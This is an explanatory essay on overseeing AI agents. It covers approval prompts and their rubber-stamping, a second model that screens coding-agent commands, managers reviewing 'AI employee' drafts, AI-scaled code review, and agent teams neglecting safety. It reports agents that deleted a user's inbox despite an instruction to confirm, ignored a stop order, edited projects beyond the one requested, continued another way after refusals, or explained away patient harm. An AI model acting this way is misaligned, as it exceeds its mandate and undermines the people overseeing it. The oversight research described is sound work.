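Refusal matters most when the person giving the orders has a lot of power. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) point out that a leader who wants to seize power illegally needs the cooperation of soldiers, police and officials, any of whom may refuse. American soldiers have a duty to disobey some unlawful orders, and civil servants have a right to refuse them, though its extent is unclear. Officials who obey can face prosecution. An AI agent can't go to prison, so if it cares only about serving its superior, its main reason to obey the law is to keep the superior out of trouble.

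Human refusal is an unreliable safeguard. In the die-roll task, 42 per cent of people cheated fully for a few cents, and Robodebt continued for years after lawyers and staff had raised concerns. It becomes stronger when an order needs several people. If five people must all cooperate and each has an independent 42 per cent chance of agreeing, the chance that all five do is

0.42⁵ ≈ 1.3 per cent.

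If five agents each comply 93 per cent of the time, the chance that all five comply is about 70 per cent. Five copies of one model will tend to make the same decision, which pushes the figure closer to 93 per cent. The human figure is too low, because real officials influence one another too, but replacing them with identical agents would still remove much of the protection that comes from having to persuade many different people.

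O'Keefe and colleagues therefore propose that AI agents in high-stakes roles, especially in government, should refuse illegal orders and refuse to use illegal means to carry out lawful ones. The proposal covers core parts of constitutional and criminal law. Engineers would not have to translate these laws into code, because language models can already read and reason about them. Governments would bar agents from certain roles unless their developers could show that the agents reliably follow the law.

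### Objections to law-following agents

More than forty scholars discussed the proposal in Cambridge in August 2025. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) summarises their objections. One is that people dislike perfect enforcement even of laws they support, such as speed limits, and that legislators may have written some rules without expecting them to be enforced every time. Limiting the duty to serious offences would meet much of this objection.

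Someone would still have to interpret the law by deciding whether agents should follow its wording or its purpose, and that decision would apply to every copy of the agent. As with Robodebt, discretion would pass from front-line staff to designers.

Refusals can also be wrong. An agent might learn that men commit more violent crimes and turn down a man's request that it would accept from a woman. An autonomous weapon that mistakenly refuses to attack a lawful target could endanger the soldiers relying on it. Some participants worried that giving agents legal duties would draw attention away from the agents' developers, while others doubted that a court could fairly judge an agent that had no right to a defence.

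A law-following agent would also miss some of what a human subordinate catches. It can refuse an unlawful order only if it knows the facts that make the order unlawful. An agent told to delete old customer accounts would have no reason to refuse if nobody had recorded the legal hold on them where it could look. People also refuse orders that are legal but dishonest, which a duty to follow the law would not cover.

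Proving that an agent is law-abiding enough for a government role may be the hardest part. Li and colleagues gave the same models two nearly identical jobs: checking experimental data against a statistical threshold and reporting the result. The models broke the rules in 67 per cent of runs when preparing a journal article, but in under 5 per cent when applying to renew a government grant. A department would therefore have to test an agent on the specific work it will do, and again whenever that work changes.

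## Approval prompts in coding agents

Before running certain commands, a coding agent's software shows the user an approval prompt, also called a permission prompt, and proceeds only if the user accepts. Users accept nearly every prompt, and in an experiment Anthropic published in August 2026, most testers accepted a clearly dangerous command. This makes the prompt a less reliable interpretive checkpoint, although it seems ideally suited to be one because the user wrote the request and the command hasn't run yet.

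### What the user sees

The model proposes a command, and the software around it checks it against a list of rules. Harmless commands, such as reading a file, usually run straight away. For others, the software holds the command and asks the user to accept it once, accept it and skip the prompt for similar commands, or reject it. After a rejection, the model can try something else.

Suppose an agent is cleaning up old customer accounts for the finance director. It writes a short program and asks to run `python3 clean_accounts.py`. The approval prompt doesn't show the 24-month cut-off in that file or whether the program archives or deletes accounts. It also leaves out the director's original wording, the number of accounts affected and whether a backup exists. The user could find out most of this by opening the file and checking the database, but that might take ten minutes, while accepting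 takes a second.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of how agents damage files, examined 290 reports of real incidents and found that 31 involved prompts that showed a command but not its effect on the files. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a routine command for clearing out temporary files and rebuilding a program. The command deletes only the temporary files in one project but deletes the source code and its history in another, because of a settings file that the prompt doesn't show.

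Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more for *Let the Agent Do It?*. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but the agent also changed others, which its permissions allowed. The researchers suggest that approval prompts should at least show whether an action can be undone and how.

### How often users accept

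Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93 per cent of approval prompts in Claude Code. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a newer figure of 97 per cent.

Many users have also arranged to see fewer prompts. Nearly half of those who use Claude Code in a terminal have written a rule that lets some commands run without approval, and many of these rules are broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off. According to The Decoder, new users approve everything automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions, and this rises to more than 40 per cent among users who have had about 750 sessions.

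A high approval rate could mean that people have stopped reading the prompts, or that the agent mostly proposes sensible commands and users have good reason to trust it. The rate alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

Suppose that 5 prompts in 1,000 propose something harmful. If users reject 7 per cent of prompts regardless of content, the expected number of harmful commands they stop is

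5 × 0.07 = 0.35.

There is a 70 per cent chance that they stop none of the five. At a 97 per cent approval rate, the number they would be expected to stop falls to 0.15.

But users may be more likely to reject a command when it is harmful. They reject 70 prompts in every 1,000, enough to include all five harmful commands. In the table, the approval rate stays at 93 per cent, and only how likely users are to reject a harmful command changes.

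| How likely users are to reject a harmful command, compared with a harmless one | Share of harmful commands rejected | Expected catch out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Equally likely | 7% | 0.35 |
| 5 times as likely | 34% | 1.7 |
| 10 times as likely | 67% | 3.3 |
| 15 times as likely | 98% | 4.9 |

A nearly useless checkpoint and a nearly perfect one can have the same approval rate. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) argues that evaluations of oversight should measure what people detect, not just whether an approval button exists. Measuring this requires planting harmful commands and counting how many people reject them.

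### Anthropic's test with a planted command

Anthropic hired 1,053 paid professional testers through a research firm for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester accepted it.

The testers rejected the dangerous command 13.6 per cent of the time, about four and a half times the 3 per cent rate at which ordinary users reject prompts. Rejections therefore seem to track harm, though weakly. At the testers' rate, people would catch an average of 0.68 of the five harmful commands. Testers caught the dangerous command about 17 per cent of the time early in a session and about 5 per cent of the time after 50 or more prompts.

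These numbers probably somewhat understate how carefully people read approval prompts. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, so they had no code of their own to lose. Testers who clicked through quickly may also have been more likely to reach 50 prompts, which would exaggerate the decline. Anthropic was also arguing for an automated replacement for the prompts. Still, the result would have to be wrong by a very large factor for careful reading to be the norm.

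### Inattention or a different kind of supervision

Users' own accounts support both explanations. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 48 per cent of those who answered the permission questions said they read requests carefully, a third skimmed them and a fifth approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) found that, in a smaller group, only 3 of 16 people read prompts carefully, while 13 used "Always Allow" simply to make the prompts go away.

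Many people supervise agents in other ways, though. In the same survey by Salerno's team, 69 per cent said they interrupt, redirect or stop an agent while it works, and 52 per cent check the result at the end. This fits Anthropic's earlier finding that experienced users interrupt Claude more often than beginners do. Someone who watches the work and steps in when it goes wrong may understand it better than someone who answers a question every ten seconds.

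Both descriptions probably fit some users, and may fit the same user on different days. Two fifths of the respondents also let agents run with little active monitoring. Watching works well when mistakes are reversible, because the user can notice a bad change an hour later and restore the old version. Most edits to code under version control are reversible in this way. Watching doesn't protect against an action like the PocketOS deletion, which took nine seconds.

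If someone clicked "accept" forty times because a deadline was close, software that learns from past approvals could treat this as a lasting preference and stop prompting for approval.

### Why people miss rare problems

Even attentive reviewers are more likely to miss a problem when problems are rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect and have mostly studied it in visual search, such as looking for weapons in X-rays of luggage. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* summarises the original experiment, in which people missed 7 per cent of targets when half the images contained one and 30 per cent when one image in a hundred did.

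*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. On average, people could tell targets from other things about as well when targets were rare as when they were common, but the amount of evidence they wanted before reporting a target changed.

The measure d′, which researchers also used to score officers' understanding of a commander's intent, shows how much this can matter. A reviewer with a d′ of 2 who favours neither answer rejects 84 per cent of harmful commands and 16 per cent of harmless ones. In the example with 1,000 prompts, the reviewer catches 4.2 of the five harmful commands and needlessly rejects about 158 others. If the same reviewer demands more evidence before rejecting a command, needless rejections could fall to about 23, but the reviewer would then catch only 2.5 of the harmful commands.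 This would seem like an improvement to someone who has never seen a harmful command and is tired of holding up harmless ones.

The meta-analysis found no reliable difference between novices and professionals such as radiologists. The effect was stronger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. Approvers get similar feedback each time they accept a command and it causes no trouble. Small studies reported larger effects than big ones, so the true effect may be weaker than the reported average. The findings also may not fully apply to approval prompts, because reading a command differs from searching an image.

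In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students searching for a letter T among Ls found more of the rare Ts when the researchers added trials that always contained one and pointed it out afterwards. False alarms stayed rare. Airports already insert fake weapons into X-ray images, mainly to train and monitor staff. In the experiment, however, the benefit was largely confined to targets that resembled the planted ones, so a firm that planted fake database deletions might not make its engineers any better at spotting a leaked password. Forcing people to wait before answering would be easy to build into a prompt, but it has not eliminated the low-prevalence effect.

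Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it against other evidence, adds to the problem because an approval prompt always comes with the agent's implied recommendation to accept. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When a suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80 to 20 per cent among the least experienced radiologists and from 82 to 46 per cent among the most experienced.

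Real systems may be wrong much less often than this simulated one, which would give people less reason to doubt them. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical training, reports that people defer more when an output is harder to verify, and that adding an explanation doesn't consistently help. A one-line command that starts a long program is especially hard to verify.

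### Asking only about risky actions

Coding agents could ask for approval less often. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that people can't approve every step of a long task, and recommends matching the amount of oversight to an action's risk and reversibility. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) makes a similar case with a model in which each question uses up some of a reviewer's limited attention.

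Claude Code generally allows reading and searching without approval. Its newer automatic mode also allows edits inside the project folder without approval, because version control can usually reverse them. Commands that could affect things outside that folder get more scrutiny.

Asking reviewers less often may not be enough. Suppose software picked out 20 of the 1,000 prompts, including all five harmful ones, and the reviewer stayed as alert as Anthropic's testers were early in a session. At a 17 per cent detection rate, the reviewer would catch an average of 0.85 of the five. The higher share of harmful commands might make the reviewer more suspicious, but an experiment with ordinary consumers found little evidence of this.

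In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an assistant through an imaginary day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

| Who decided what needed approval | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions blocked |
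|---|---|---|
| Nobody, since every action did | 18 | 60% |
| A model | 10 | 54% |
| The user, through standing rules | 10.9 | 40% |

The model had picked out all seven unrequested actions, so people in that group faced fewer distractions, but they blocked no more of those actions than people who had to approve everything. The standing rules covered categories such as spending money or deleting things, and users could set each to "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so they still had to decide when an action came up, which they had hoped to avoid. They then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they saw.

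Some of those approvals were probably deliberate. Nearly everyone approved a phone call to the airport to confirm the flight, which is a reasonable task for an assistant. A session of 18 actions is also too short to cause the fatigue that builds up over a working day.

### Approving the plan

Another approach is to have the user approve a plan before work starts. In the Claude Code figures, users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presents, but only 3 per cent of individual permission requests. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) suggests that this is partly because plans and previews of file edits give the user the most information, whereas most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on one line.

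A plan for the customer accounts might read "delete all accounts with no activity for 24 months". The director would see both the cut-off and the word "delete", and could correct either in the same terms as the original request. Asking the director to approve a plan therefore also works as a clarifying question, even if the agent never noticed that the request was ambiguous.

Users may reject a plan because they thought of something better, not because they caught a mistake, and Anthropic doesn't report how many harmful plans people accept. Plan review also happens too early to catch some problems. In HiL-Bench, agents discovered most of the gaps in their instructions only after they had started, and a plan can't account for a legal hold that nobody has found yet. The agent would have to check with the user again when the plan changed.

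### A second model that screens commands

Anthropic addresses approval fatigue with auto mode, in which a second model judges commands instead of the user. Anthropic began making it the default for most individual and team plans on 14 August 2026, and *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that a later version extended this to every plan.

The screening model reads the user's messages and the agent's commands. It doesn't see the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to get a command approved. A quick check errs towards blocking, and a slower one reconsiders whatever the quick check flagged. If the screening model blocks a command, the agent receives the reason and tries to find a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the software goes back to asking the user for approval.

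When Anthropic first described the system, the system blocked well under 1% of harmless commands and missed about one in six of the actions that had gone too far in real use, though the second figure is based on only 52 cases. At these rates, the system would catch about four of the five harmful commands among the 1,000 prompts and block about four harmless ones.

In the later experiment, auto mode blocked 89.0 per cent of the dangerous commands that the testers saw, including 800 that a tester had accepted. The testers rejected only six that auto mode had let through, so counting their rejections as well would have raised the share blocked to 89.6 per cent. The software developer Simon Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant confirmation but points out that it still misses roughly one dangerous command in ten.

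Evidence from everyday use supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, and some may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work.

Vague requests are the hardest for the screening model to judge. In one of Anthropic's examples of an action the model should block, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (old lines of development in a code project). The agent prepared to delete the shared copies, although the user might have meant only the local ones. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but treated a loose phrase like this as consent.

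*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 128 requests that were deliberately vague about the target, extent or risk of an action. Auto mode missed about four in five of the actions that went too far. This was partly because edits inside the project folder skip the screen, but the screen also missed about seven in ten of those it did examine, and blocked nearly a third of the acceptable ones. Anthropic has strengthened the screen since that test in April 2026, but a second model that reads "old" still has no more information than the first about what the director meant by it.

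Better evidence helps the screen with a different problem, commands whose effects are hidden. Wu and colleagues built a system called Caper that runs each command in a sealed copy of the project, records what changes and gives a short report to a separate model. If that model approves, Caper keeps the changes. Otherwise it restores the earlier state and tells the agent why. In tests with harmful behaviour hidden inside ordinary tools, fewer than one task in ten ended in harm, compared with about seven in ten without any approval. Caper almost never blocked harmless versions of the same tasks. When the model had to predict a command's effects instead of observing them, it prevented as much harm but blocked about three in five of the harmless versions.

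The Caper study didn't test whether people make better decisions with such a report. A line like "this will delete 4,112 accounts" would give the director something to react to. Caper can't undo an email or a form once it leaves the sealed copy, so it blocks outside connections during the trial run.

### An enforced gate and an instruction to ask

Users can also tell an agent to check with them first. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent started deleting messages from the researcher's real inbox anyway and kept going when told to stop.

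An instruction like this is only text in the model's input. The model usually follows it but may misjudge whether it applies, as Claude Haiku 4.5 did when it expected one more confirmation page before a form was submitted. An enforced gate is part of the software that runs the commands. The model can only propose a deletion, and the software won't carry it out until it receives approval from somewhere the model can't write to. For the same reason, a downloaded project's settings file can't switch off Claude Code's prompts.

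*Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) tested an approval gate in simulations of software that controls robots. The gate stopped every high-risk request that lacked approval, and without it all of them went ahead. A random number generator issued the approvals, which illustrates how little the gate contributes to the judgment. The gate guarantees that someone gets the chance to refuse, but it is useless if that person accepts everything.

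An approval prompt also covers only the actions that trigger it. A practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues refused several of an agent's requests, and the agent then stopped asking and continued another way. The practitioner couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the refusals. Someone who rejects a command to read a password file may mean "not that file" or "don't do anything that needs my password", and an ordinary reject button doesn't distinguish between them.

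## Reviewing AI-produced work: managers, engineers and other agents

A person reviewing finished work can read the document or run the code before anyone relies on it, whereas a person answering an approval prompt has to predict what an action will do. Faults should be easier to find in a review, but finding them takes longer, and AI agents now finish work much faster than people can read it. In 2026 researchers published studies of managers who review documents, engineers who review code and AI agents that review one another.

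### Managers and "AI employees"

Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance for *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, and 23 per cent said their organisation gives AI agents names and job titles and lists them on the organisation chart. The researchers then tested whether this practice changes how carefully managers check a document.

About a week after the survey, 857 of the managers took part in an experiment. Each had 20 minutes to review five documents with planted errors. Human resources managers reviewed job descriptions, and finance managers reviewed budgets. Everyone in a field got the same documents, but the introduction gave different accounts of who had drafted them. Some managers read that they had produced the drafts themselves with an AI tool. Others read that the drafts came from ALEX-3, an AI employee that had reported to them for six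 months and appeared on their department's organization chart. The rest read that the drafts came from Alex, a recently hired person who also reported to them.

Across the 813 managers who passed an attention check, the label had no significant effect on any main outcome, but it did have an effect among managers whose firms already list AI agents on their charts.

| Managers in firms with AI agents on the chart | "AI tool" | "AI employee" |
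|---|---|---|
| Planted errors caught | 37% | About 30% |
| Asked for another reviewer when asking could cost them money | 50% | About 72% |
| Share of responsibility they gave themselves | 51% | About 42% |
| Share of responsibility they gave the AI system | 19% | About 27% |

The rise in requests for another reviewer is 44 per cent in relative terms. Wiles and colleagues also give a 16 per cent fall in "error catching", but that figure refers to F1, a score that penalises false alarms as well as missed errors:

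F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Here P is the share of flagged passages that were errors, and R is the share of planted errors that the manager flagged. A manager who flags ten passages, seven of them correctly, in documents with 20 planted errors has a P of 0.7, an R of 0.35 and an F1 of about 0.47. The "AI employee" label lowered F1 from 0.44 to about 0.37, a 16 per cent drop. The share of errors caught fell by about 19 per cent.

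These numbers come from a March 2026 draft. Human Resources Director's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* gives the same 16 per cent for the version published in July, while HeadTopics' *「AI社員」が作った資料、人の書類よりチェックが甘くなる？*, a Japanese account of another version, gives 17. Many reports give 18. BCG, where several of the researchers work, says in *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* that managers identified 18 per cent fewer errors in a study of more than 1,200 managers. That figure is about right, but the summary omits that the effect appeared only in firms with AI agents on the chart. A reader would assume it applies to managers in general, for whom the experiment found no significant effect.

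If the 23 per cent applies to the people who finished the experiment, each label had only about 60 managers from firms that put AI agents on their charts. The label's effect on F1 was 0.084 lower in these firms than in the others, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 0.01 to 0.16, so the true difference could be very small. The researchers also couldn't randomly assign firms to put agents on their charts. The firms that do are larger and more often in technology, and although the researchers found that neither size nor industry explained the pattern, some other difference might. The experiment therefore doesn't show that adding an agent to the chart makes managers careless.

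The label also matters less than how many errors managers missed without it. Managers who thought they were checking a tool's drafts missed about three in five of the planted errors. They had only four minutes per document, but managers often review under time pressure. In the survey, 66 per cent of respondents in firms with AI agents on the chart said they review AI-generated content more thoroughly.

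### Asking a colleague to check

Matthew Kropp, one of the researchers, told Fortune (2026) that managers who ask for another reviewer are passing the buck and making work for somebody else, but the experiment gives some reason to doubt that this was all they were doing. When another review was free, nearly everyone asked for one. In the version that the researchers used for their main result, managers who asked for another review earned money if they had caught fewer than half of the errors and lost money if they had caught most of them. Since the average manager caught well under half, asking was usually the right choice. In the firms with AI agents on the chart, the "AI employee" label raised the share of managers whose choice matched their performance by about 17 percentage points. Managers who saw the label checked the work less well, but they seem to have asked for help when they needed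 it.

A second review can make up for a weaker first one. Suppose the second reviewer always catches 37 per cent of whatever errors remain. With the "AI tool" label, the first manager catches 37 per cent and asks for help half the time, so together they catch

0.37 + 0.50 × 0.63 × 0.37 ≈ 49 per cent.

With the "AI employee" label, the first manager catches 30 per cent and asks for help 72 per cent of the time:

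0.30 + 0.72 × 0.70 × 0.37 ≈ 49 per cent.

The two labels then lead to the same number of missed errors, but the "AI employee" label requires 22 more second reviews per 100 managers, which fits Kropp's complaint about extra work. Real pairs of reviewers would probably catch fewer errors, because an error that one person overlooks is often hard for the next to see too. The second reviewer may also assume the first read the document carefully.

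### Who answers for an agent's mistake

Krass's *Adding AI to the Org Chart?* describes a firm that named its agent Kevin. When something goes wrong, people there ask why Kevin made a mistake, but nobody can discipline Kevin, so asking this doesn't hold anyone accountable. The experiment is only modest evidence that the label shifts responsibility, since the difference between the two kinds of firm had borderline statistical significance. But managers disagree about who is responsible even without such labels. Entrepreneur's *Who's at Fault When AI Makes a Serious Mistake?* reports a Wharton School survey of more than 1,000 business leaders. About a quarter would hold the employee who used the AI responsible, a quarter that employee's manager, and a similar share the company's risk team. About a tenth blamed the supplier, and another tenth weren't sure.

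The same article describes an employee at a large American retailer who used AI to automate emails to customers. Because of a mistake in the instructions, the AI sent false refund and cancellation messages to more than 18,000 people in under six hours. The story comes from an executive at a company that sells employee-monitoring software, and it is unclear from the story who was supposed to check the messages. If the retailer's managers were like those in the Wharton survey, three people might each have thought that checking them was someone else's job.

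Wiles recommends giving every agent a human owner who answers for its mistakes. Nobody tested this in the experiment, but it would at least settle who is responsible before something goes wrong. The owner still needs a reason to check the work closely. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises work by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who argue that more reliable AI can make it more expensive to motivate the people overseeing it.

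Suppose a careful check takes $5 worth of the reviewer's effort, always finds any error, and earns a bonus only when it finds one. If one document in ten contains an error, the bonus has to be at least $50 to make checking worthwhile. If one in a thousand does, it has to be at least $5,000. The average payment is $5 per document in both cases, but in the second the reviewer would have to check about a thousand documents for each bonus, and most people would prefer a steady wage. With a steady wage, though, the employer can't easily tell a reviewer who checked and found nothing from one who didn't check.

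### Developers who doubled their output

Software companies have reviewed finished work systematically for years. An engineer proposes a change to the shared code in a pull request, which a colleague normally reads and approves before the change takes effect. The company keeps a record of every request, review and comment, so researchers can see how reviewing changes when the amount of work rises.

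*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a medium-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double, within a year, the number of changes they merged into the shared code. The company did not limit their spending on AI tools. Ten months later, the average developer was submitting about twice as many changes as before.

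| | Before the order | By the end of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Changes submitted per active developer per month | 21 | 44 |
| Changes that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Changes on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Changes that an AI tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |

AI probably doesn't account for the whole increase. Developers chose when to start using it and how much, and output was also rising across the company for other reasons. After allowing for company-wide trends, the researchers estimate that AI multiplied a developer's output by about 1.5. They also found that the median change nearly doubled in length, so developers hadn't simply split their work into smaller pieces to meet the target. Reviewers therefore had more changes to read, and the changes were typically longer.

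The company as a whole was producing 3.1 times as many changes, but only 1.5 times as many people were reviewing them, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment.

For every 100 changes in early 2025, there were about 310 in April 2026. If the shares in the table apply to those totals, the number of changes that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99, a much larger increase than the percentages alone show. The number that drew a comment from a person also rose, from 39 to about 65, so human reviewers as a group were doing more of this work than before.

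An approval without a comment isn't necessarily careless, because a reviewer may read a good change closely and have nothing to add. Some reviewers clearly did look at the changes labelled as AI-written, which drew about 9 per cent more human comments than comparable changes and took about 20 per cent longer to go from the first human review to acceptance.

### How a review queue grows

A reviewer who is busy only half the time might seem able to take on twice as much work. In practice, delays become severe well before the reviewer reaches full capacity. In the simplest model from queueing theory, changes arrive at random times and some take longer to review than others. If λ changes arrive per day on average and the reviewer can handle μ per day, the average time from submission to decision is

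1 / (μ − λ) days.

For a reviewer who can handle ten changes a day:

| Changes arriving per day | Average time to a decision |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 days |
| 8 | 0.5 days |
| 9 | 1 day |
| 9.5 | 2 days |
| 10 | The backlog grows without limit |

At five changes a day, the reviewer is often idle and can use that time to catch up after busy hours. At nine a day, a busy morning creates a backlog that takes a long time to clear. At ten, the reviewer can keep up only if changes arrive at perfectly regular intervals and all take the same time to read. The load doubled at this company, so a reviewer who started at five changes a day would now receive ten and would never catch up.

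Real backlogs don't grow forever, because people respond to them, sometimes by reading faster. If the reviewer spends half as long on each change, they can handle 20 a day. With ten arriving a day, the average time then falls to 0.1 days, which is shorter than before the load doubled. A manager who watches only waiting times would conclude that reviewing had improved. The rise in silent approvals is what one would expect if reviewers were reading faster, though the records don't show how long anyone spent reading.

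Another response is to let some changes skip human review. Late in the study, the company began letting AI tools review and approve some changes. If 20 changes arrive each day and software approves 12 of them, the remaining eight wait half a day on average. *Minimal Oversight* (2026) supports this kind of selection, on the grounds that a reviewer who rechecks reliable code has less time for fragile code. But the selection has to be good, because a change that looks routine can still break something the software has no information about, just as the request to clean up customer accounts looked routine until someone mentioned the lawsuit.

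He et al. advise companies to set targets for how many changes people review and how thoroughly, and to decide in advance which changes can go through without human review.

### What a stable rate of reversals shows

When a change causes trouble, engineers can revert it to restore the earlier code. The share of changes that were reverts fell slightly, though it should have risen if thinner reviewing had let many more serious faults through. In the week or two after an AI-written change, developers also weren't significantly more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is good evidence that the company had not begun shipping large amounts of broken code. It also suggests that some of the human reviews that disappeared had been catching little.

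But engineers revert a change only after someone notices a fault and attributes it to that change. A security hole may go unnoticed until an attacker finds it, and code that is hard to maintain may work correctly for years. Engineers may also fix a fault with a new change instead of reverting the old one. The researchers estimate that, at the level of AI use developers had reached by April 2026, bug fixes per developer were 2.6 times as high, while changes of all kinds were 1.8 times as high. They couldn't tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones.

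The number of flawed changes can also grow while their share stays the same. If one change in 500 contains a flaw that takes a year to surface, a company that triples the number of changes it makes will also triple the number of these flaws it adds each month, and the reversal rate will show no problem in the meantime.

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most empirical studies of oversight have the opposite weakness, because they use artificial checking tasks in controlled settings. In the ALEX-3 experiment, for example, the researchers planted the errors, so they could measure what share managers caught. The software company's records cover two years of real work, but nobody knows how many faults there were to catch. *READY or Not* (2026) recommends measuring how often a review succeeds, or openly stating the success rate as an assumption, before relying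 on the review. A company could measure the rate by planting faults, much as Anthropic tested approval prompts with a planted command.

### AI reviewers

By the end of the study, AI tools were reviewing more of the company's changes than people were. How well they can replace human reviewers depends partly on whether they find the same things. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compared AI and human reviews of papers in the Nature family of journals, with 45 scientists judging the reviews. The AI reviewers did well in some respects. When they raised a point that no human reviewer had, it was correct 82 per cent of the time.

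AI reviewers repeated one another more than human reviewers did, which made a group of them less useful than a group of people. Two human reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper only 3.4 per cent of the time, compared with 5.1 per cent for a human and an AI reviewer and 20.9 per cent for two AI reviewers. A journal that adds one AI reviewer to a human panel therefore gains a fairly independent reader, but a second and third will repeat more of what the first found. These figures may not apply to code, which differs from scientific papers and which reviewers can test, but a company that uses three AI tools to check its code should still find out whether they miss the same faults.

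### Agents that check less in teams

Companies also divide large jobs among several AI agents, which may then have to review each other's work. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of copies of the same model, using five of Anthropic's Claude models and about 30 runs of each arrangement.

In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a patient with untreated sepsis would die. The agents had instructions to catch at least 95 per cent of sepsis cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000. The researchers had made it impossible to do both, so the agents had to choose between treating enough patients and keeping to the budget. Of the 100 patients in the final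 test, 28 had sepsis. Meeting the 95 per cent target required treating at least 27 of them, which would cost an average of $1,445 per patient even if nobody else was treated. A program that kept to the budget could treat only 14 people.

A single agent did the whole job. In the team, a project manager agent split the job into eight parts and gave each to a different coding agent. The teams' programs caught fewer sepsis cases than the single agent's programs. The gap was 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, and about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.6, but only 1 to 5 points for the other two. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five, at 3 points. A company therefore can't predict how a team will behave from how capable the model is or how the team did on another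 job.

The researchers attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, a term psychologists have used since the 1960s for people becoming less likely to act when others could act instead. In the sepsis task, teams of agents were less likely to run the finished program on real data, to discover that it was missing patients, and to fix the problem if they did discover it. Some agents noticed the harm but explained it away, or left it to another agent because it was outside their part of the work.

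This behaviour is often sensible. Developers train agents to stick to the job they are given, and an agent that rewrites others' files whenever it disagrees with them could do a lot of damage. But when all eight coding agents stick to their own parts, none of them checks whether the whole program is safe.

### Why a safety lead helped more than mutual review

Srinivasan and colleagues tried several ways to close the gap. They had agents review each other's parts and let reviewers demand changes until satisfied. In another version, they told reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system. They also told every coding agent that it was personally responsible for the system's safety and should fix any problem it saw, whatever its source. None of these reliably helped, though a group chat partly helped some models.

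Making one coding agent the safety lead worked better, though not for every model. The lead was allowed to change any file and was responsible for making sure the finished program met the safety goal. A safety document helped modestly when used alone. The project manager wrote it before dividing up the work and gave it to the coding agents along with their parts. In the sepsis task, only the lead and the document together reliably brought teams back to the level of a single agent. The combination also did best in the news task, although a gap of 8 points remained for Opus 4.6.

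To see how these arrangements worked, the researchers had another Claude model read the agents' records. For each run, it noted whether any agent had tested the whole program, found harm and tried to fix it. If an arrangement works by getting agents to do these things, its advantage should shrink once the analysis accounts for them.

| Arrangement in the sepsis task | Gain over an ordinary team, in percentage points | Gain left after accounting for testing, discovery and fixing |
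|---|---|---|
| One agent alone | 24 | 4 |
| Safety lead | 26 | 6 |
| Safety document | 15 | 14 |
| Safety lead and document | 32 | 12 |

Most of the safety lead's advantage disappears, so the lead seems to have helped by testing and repairing the program. The document's advantage hardly changes. Agents with the document didn't test more or find more problems, and the researchers infer that it made them more cautious from the start when working on their own parts. The two arrangements may work well together because they help in different ways.

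The failures suggest that the lead may have done better because it had the authority to fix anything and no colleague with the same job. Reviewers told to think about the whole system had the right question, but each still had one colleague's part to approve. When every agent was told to fix anything, they all had the authority, but each could assume that another would do it. The researchers didn't vary these features one at a time, so this is an interpretation rather than a result.

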